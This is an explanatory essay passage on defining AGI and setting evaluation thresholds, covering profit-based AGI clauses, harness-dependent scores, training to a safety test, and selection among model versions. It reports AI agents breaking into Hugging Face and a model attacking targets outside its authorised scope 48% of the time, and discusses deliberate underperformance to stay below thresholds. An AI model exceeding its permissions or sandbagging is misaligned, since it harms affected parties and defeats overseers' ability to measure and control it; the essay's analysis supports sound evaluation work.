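We could avoid this by valuing all work at the prices of some fixed year, but the result then depends on which year we choose. In 1750 most work was farm work, and a fleet of self-driving ploughs and harvesters might outperform people at most of it without being intelligent in any interesting sense.

In December 2024 The Information reported that an agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft counted AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. The companies needed to decide when their rights and duties would change, and a sum of money suits that purpose because accountants can check it. It would be absurd as a definition of intelligence, since a narrow program for placing advertisements could earn that much, and a brilliant general system would earn nothing if its owners gave it away. In October 2025 the companies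 announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The panel's members can consider more than profits, but they will need some definition of their own.

A threshold of this kind is stipulated, so it can't be false, though it can trigger the wrong decision. But if a company's profits passed $100 billion and it announced on that basis that it had created general intelligence, the announcement could be false.

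### Thresholds that become training targets

Suppose a regulator requires extra security for any model that scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra would meet that threshold with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness. The regulator should use the higher score, because people who want to misuse a model will give it whatever software makes it most capable. But someone comparing the work of two developers has good reason to prefer the Standard harness. A threshold therefore has to specify the test conditions, and the right conditions depend on the decision the threshold is used for.

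A bigger problem arises when developers train a model to do well on the safety test. Suppose a model might do something harmful in 10,000 kinds of situation, and a test covers 100 of them. Developers may release the model only if it never misbehaves in the test. At first it misbehaves in 5% of all situations and fails about 5 of the 100, so the test measures its misbehaviour accurately. The developers then train it on those 100 situations until it passes. If the training affects nothing else, the model still misbehaves in 495 of the 10,000 situations, or 4.95%. If the training also removes 80% of the misbehaviour elsewhere, 99 situations remain, or about 1%. The test result is 0% in both cases, so it no longer shows whether the model has improved a lot or hardly at all.

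Testing the model on 100 fresh situations would help, since we would expect about five failures in the first case and one in the second. But the developers mustn't train on the fresh situations as well, and even choosing between models can cause trouble. Suppose they try 20 versions of a model, all of them dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of passing the fresh test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

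1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the developers release whichever version passes, they will probably release a dangerous one, although nobody has trained on the test or cheated.

These considerations affect how much a good safety result proves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. OpenAI built it in response to a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, attacked something outside the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. If OpenAI had trained Astra on similar tasks, however, the result would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in other situations. The number of runs also matters, just as the number of lifeless samples does when we check a test for life. A hundred runs without a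 violation would make us reasonably confident only that a model oversteps less than 3% of the time.

Developers may also have a reason to keep a score down. If the law imposed strict controls on any system with an AGI Score of 100%, a company could leave out sound processing and stay at 90% indefinitely. The system could still be as capable of breaking into computer networks as one that scored 100%. Legislators concerned about that danger would do better to base the threshold on the ability to break into networks. They would also need evaluators who can keep their tests secret, replace them regularly, and look for signs that a model is deliberately doing badly.
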